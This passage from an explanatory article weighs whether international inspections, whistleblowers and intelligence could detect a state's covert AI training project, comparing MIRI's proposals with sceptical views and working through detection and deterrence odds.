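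An insider in a covert AI program might be able to provide better proof than one in a nuclear program. The photographs from al Kibar showed the reactor but not what Syria meant to do with its plutonium. Someone who copied a training run's logs and code could show what the chips had been doing, if other governments could rule out a forgery. Those governments would still want physical evidence.

### How good would the odds have to be?

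MIRI makes the most optimistic case, arguing that the obstacle is political will rather than technology. If leaders came to believe that superintelligence could kill everyone, they would accept intrusive inspections, spend billions of dollars improving them, and threaten to destroy the data centers of any country that refused inspection. Meanwhile, unmonitored chips would wear out, and new ones would go straight into monitored buildings.

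The institute would also restrict research. Developers would have to report any training run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and hand over the code so inspectors could check that it used only approved techniques. A covert project could then no longer test new algorithms at scale on monitored chips.

Political will is a lot to assume, and it would not solve every problem. 500,000 H100e could complete Parshall's largest run in about a month, years before the chips wore out. MIRI itself cites early research in which about two-thirds of recent AI innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide. A covert project could develop many of its methods on equipment too small to require registration, then test them on its hidden chips.

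Koopmanschap and Barten are more sceptical. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as sites shrink, and they argue that verification depends on it. If the search fails, inspectors see only the chips that states choose to show them.

Nuclear inspection has always had a similar gap, though, because small centrifuge plants are hard to find. Even so, few states have tried to build one in secret. A would-be violator has to worry about every way of being found. Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence as three largely independent layers. If each independently had a 20 percent chance of exposing a project in a year, their combined chance would be 49 percent, just above the 48 percent that a two-year run requires in the earlier example. In practice they would not be fully independent, because a state that hires only its most loyal people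 weakens all three at once.

The chance of detection needed to deter a state depends on what the state hopes to gain. Under the deterrence rule Parshall uses, a 73 percent chance is enough if the penalty is at least two-fifths of the gain. At 28 percent, the penalty must be about 2.6 times the gain. A government that expects a decisive strategic advantage may risk almost any penalty, which is why MIRI wants the threat of force behind its agreement.

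The article also discusses a way to prepare for a covert project that goes undetected. An international authority could run its own closely supervised project, with as many chips as it thinks a cheat might have, to learn what such a project could achieve. The author is undecided about the idea because the supervised project might itself create the dangerous system that the agreement is meant to prevent.
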